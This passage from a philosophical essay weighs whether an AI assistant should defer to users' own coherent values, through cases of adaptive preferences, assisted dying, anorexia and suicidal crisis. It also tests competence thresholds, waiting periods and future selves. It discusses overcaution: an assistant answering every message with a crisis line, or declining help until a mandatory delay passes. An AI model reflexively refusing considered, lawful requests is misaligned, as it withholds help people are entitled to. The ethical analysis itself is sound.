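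Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders often think people's values have adapted to oppression when those people have only accepted a trade-off. A woman may eat last because her standing in the household depends on it, even though she still wants more food. Coherence-only assistance handles such cases well, because the AI asks what she wants and looks for a way to get it with less risk to her standing. An adviser who assumed that oppression had damaged her values might lecture her on self-respect without helping her get more food.

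Khader still thinks some preferences are adaptive in the troubling sense. In her account, these preferences formed under bad conditions, conflict with the person's basic flourishing, and would probably change if the person examined them and lived under better conditions. She favours talking with people and improving their conditions over forcing them. So in practice, she and a defender of the policy differ mainly over whether an assistant may raise the subject unasked. Khader would allow it, appealing to a minimal idea of flourishing that she thinks people from many cultures could share.

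### A considered request for assisted dying

The case for deference is strongest when someone near death has thought carefully about choosing to die. Margaret, who is 72 and has motor neurone disease, lives where assisted dying is legal. She has discussed it with her doctors and children for eight months. She loves her family and would like to live longer in good health, but she can't, and she doesn't want to go through the last stage of the illness.

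The assistant should still run its checks. If Margaret believes that she will suffocate in pain, and palliative care could prevent this, it should tell her. It should also ask whether there is anything she still hopes to do. If she knows all this and hasn't changed her mind, it should help her understand the law, prepare questions for her doctor and write to her grandchildren. If it answered each message with a crisis line, it would be treating her as it should treat Elena, and she would be right to find this insulting.

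Even considered wishes can waver. Harvey Chochinov and colleagues (1999) asked 168 terminally ill cancer patients to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. Patients' largest changes within twelve hours averaged about 30 points. In Oregon, where assisted dying has been legal since 1997, about a third of the people whom doctors approve never go ahead. Some die of their illness first, and others may mainly have wanted the option.

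Assisted dying laws require more than a coherent wish to die. In Oregon, two doctors must confirm that the patient is capable of deciding and has six months or less to live. A healthy 40-year-old whose wish to die was just as consistent and informed would not qualify. Someone who wants an assistant to help Margaret but not the 40-year-old is judging whether there is a good reason to die, and the coherence-only policy leaves that judgement to the user.

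### A competence threshold

A defender of coherence-only assistance could restrict deference to users who are competent to decide. Harcarik and colleagues propose a threshold for competence that seems well suited to the policy because it tests whether a person can value things, regardless of what they value. The person must have values, be able to access them, reason with them and act on the result. A patient so depressed that he doesn't care what happens may fail the first requirement. Intense fear can keep a patient from meeting the second, patients who keep reversing their decisions may fail the third, and the woman who couldn't eat the melon fails the fourth.

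Two safeguards protect people with unusual values. The impairment must be substantial, and it must result from an explainable dysfunction of the mind or brain. A man who wants surgeons to remove a healthy leg because it feels alien to him can pass if he weighs his distress against life without the leg and acts on his conclusion.

Much of this threshold is close to coherence-only, because it tests whether people can use their own values. But Harcarik and colleagues say that once a patient falls below it, what happens next should depend on the patient's interests, which are an outside standard. They also say that assessing someone with anorexia requires extended discussion, so an assistant that has known a user for ten minutes could seldom do it.

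Mina would probably pass. *Three Sources of Incapacity in Anorexia Nervosa* (2026) attributes incapacity to deep internal conflict, compulsion and irrationality. Mina shows no internal conflict, and it's hard to call her irrational without judging her ends. Compulsion is a more promising ground for finding incapacity. *Problems of Control* discusses English cases in which judges gave weight to it, including one in which a woman's fear of gaining weight "overpowers all other thoughts". If Mina couldn't eat even if she changed her mind, a court might find that she lacked capacity, but nothing she told an assistant would reveal this inability.

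The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins offers a threshold for incapacity that Mina would meet. As Harcarik and colleagues describe it, a patient may lack capacity if she is making a serious prudential mistake and has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. This gives the result most people want, but it requires judging that Mina's choice is bad for her.

### A waiting period

Requiring a delay before irreversible steps is easier for the assistant because it doesn't have to diagnose anyone. It could decline to help with any plan that would end the user's life until she had repeated the request over several weeks. This suits suicidal crises, where intent is often brief and the risk peaks early. Oregon's assisted-dying law normally requires a 15-day delay, which doctors can waive for patients who are likely to die sooner.

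If everyone agreed to the delay in advance, it would be much like Owen's instruction about Friday. Many people would probably accept it, knowing they might someday have a terrible night. But Elena hasn't agreed to anything, and a delay she can't waive is a fixed limit. Applying the same delay to every irreversible choice would make it more neutral, but few people would accept a compulsory wait before a vasectomy or the sale of a family home.

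The policy's main weakness is that the assistant would help once the delay ends, even if the user is still ill. A 20-year-old with severe depression may repeat his request every day for a month, and the assistant would then grant it when he needs treatment. Anorexia often lasts for years, so Mina would still want the same help after the delay, and she would be thinner by then.

### Counting past and future selves

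The remaining option is to apply the test of coherence to a whole life. Elena's wish to die would then conflict with what she wanted last year and will probably want next year. Owen's Friday preference would conflict with the ones he has from Sunday to Thursday. Parfit's man who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would also be inconsistent.

But as Greif's objection to Street showed, a person may not care now about what she will value later. To count her later wishes anyway, a designer needs the premise that all parts of a life matter equally. Henry Sidgwick defended a similar principle in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), and many people find it obvious. It is still a claim about what matters, and Mina could reject it without contradicting herself.

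Mina's future self also depends on what happens now. If doctors treat her, she may join the women who were glad of it. If nobody does, she may die, or live for years with the same values and resent anyone who interferes. The assistant can't find out which future self to consult until someone has decided whether to treat her. Deferring to future selves would also count in favour of a cult whose converts were grateful afterwards.

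A designer could count the future selves that result from recovery but not those that result from indoctrination. That would give the right answer about Mina, but the designer would need to know which changes make a person well.
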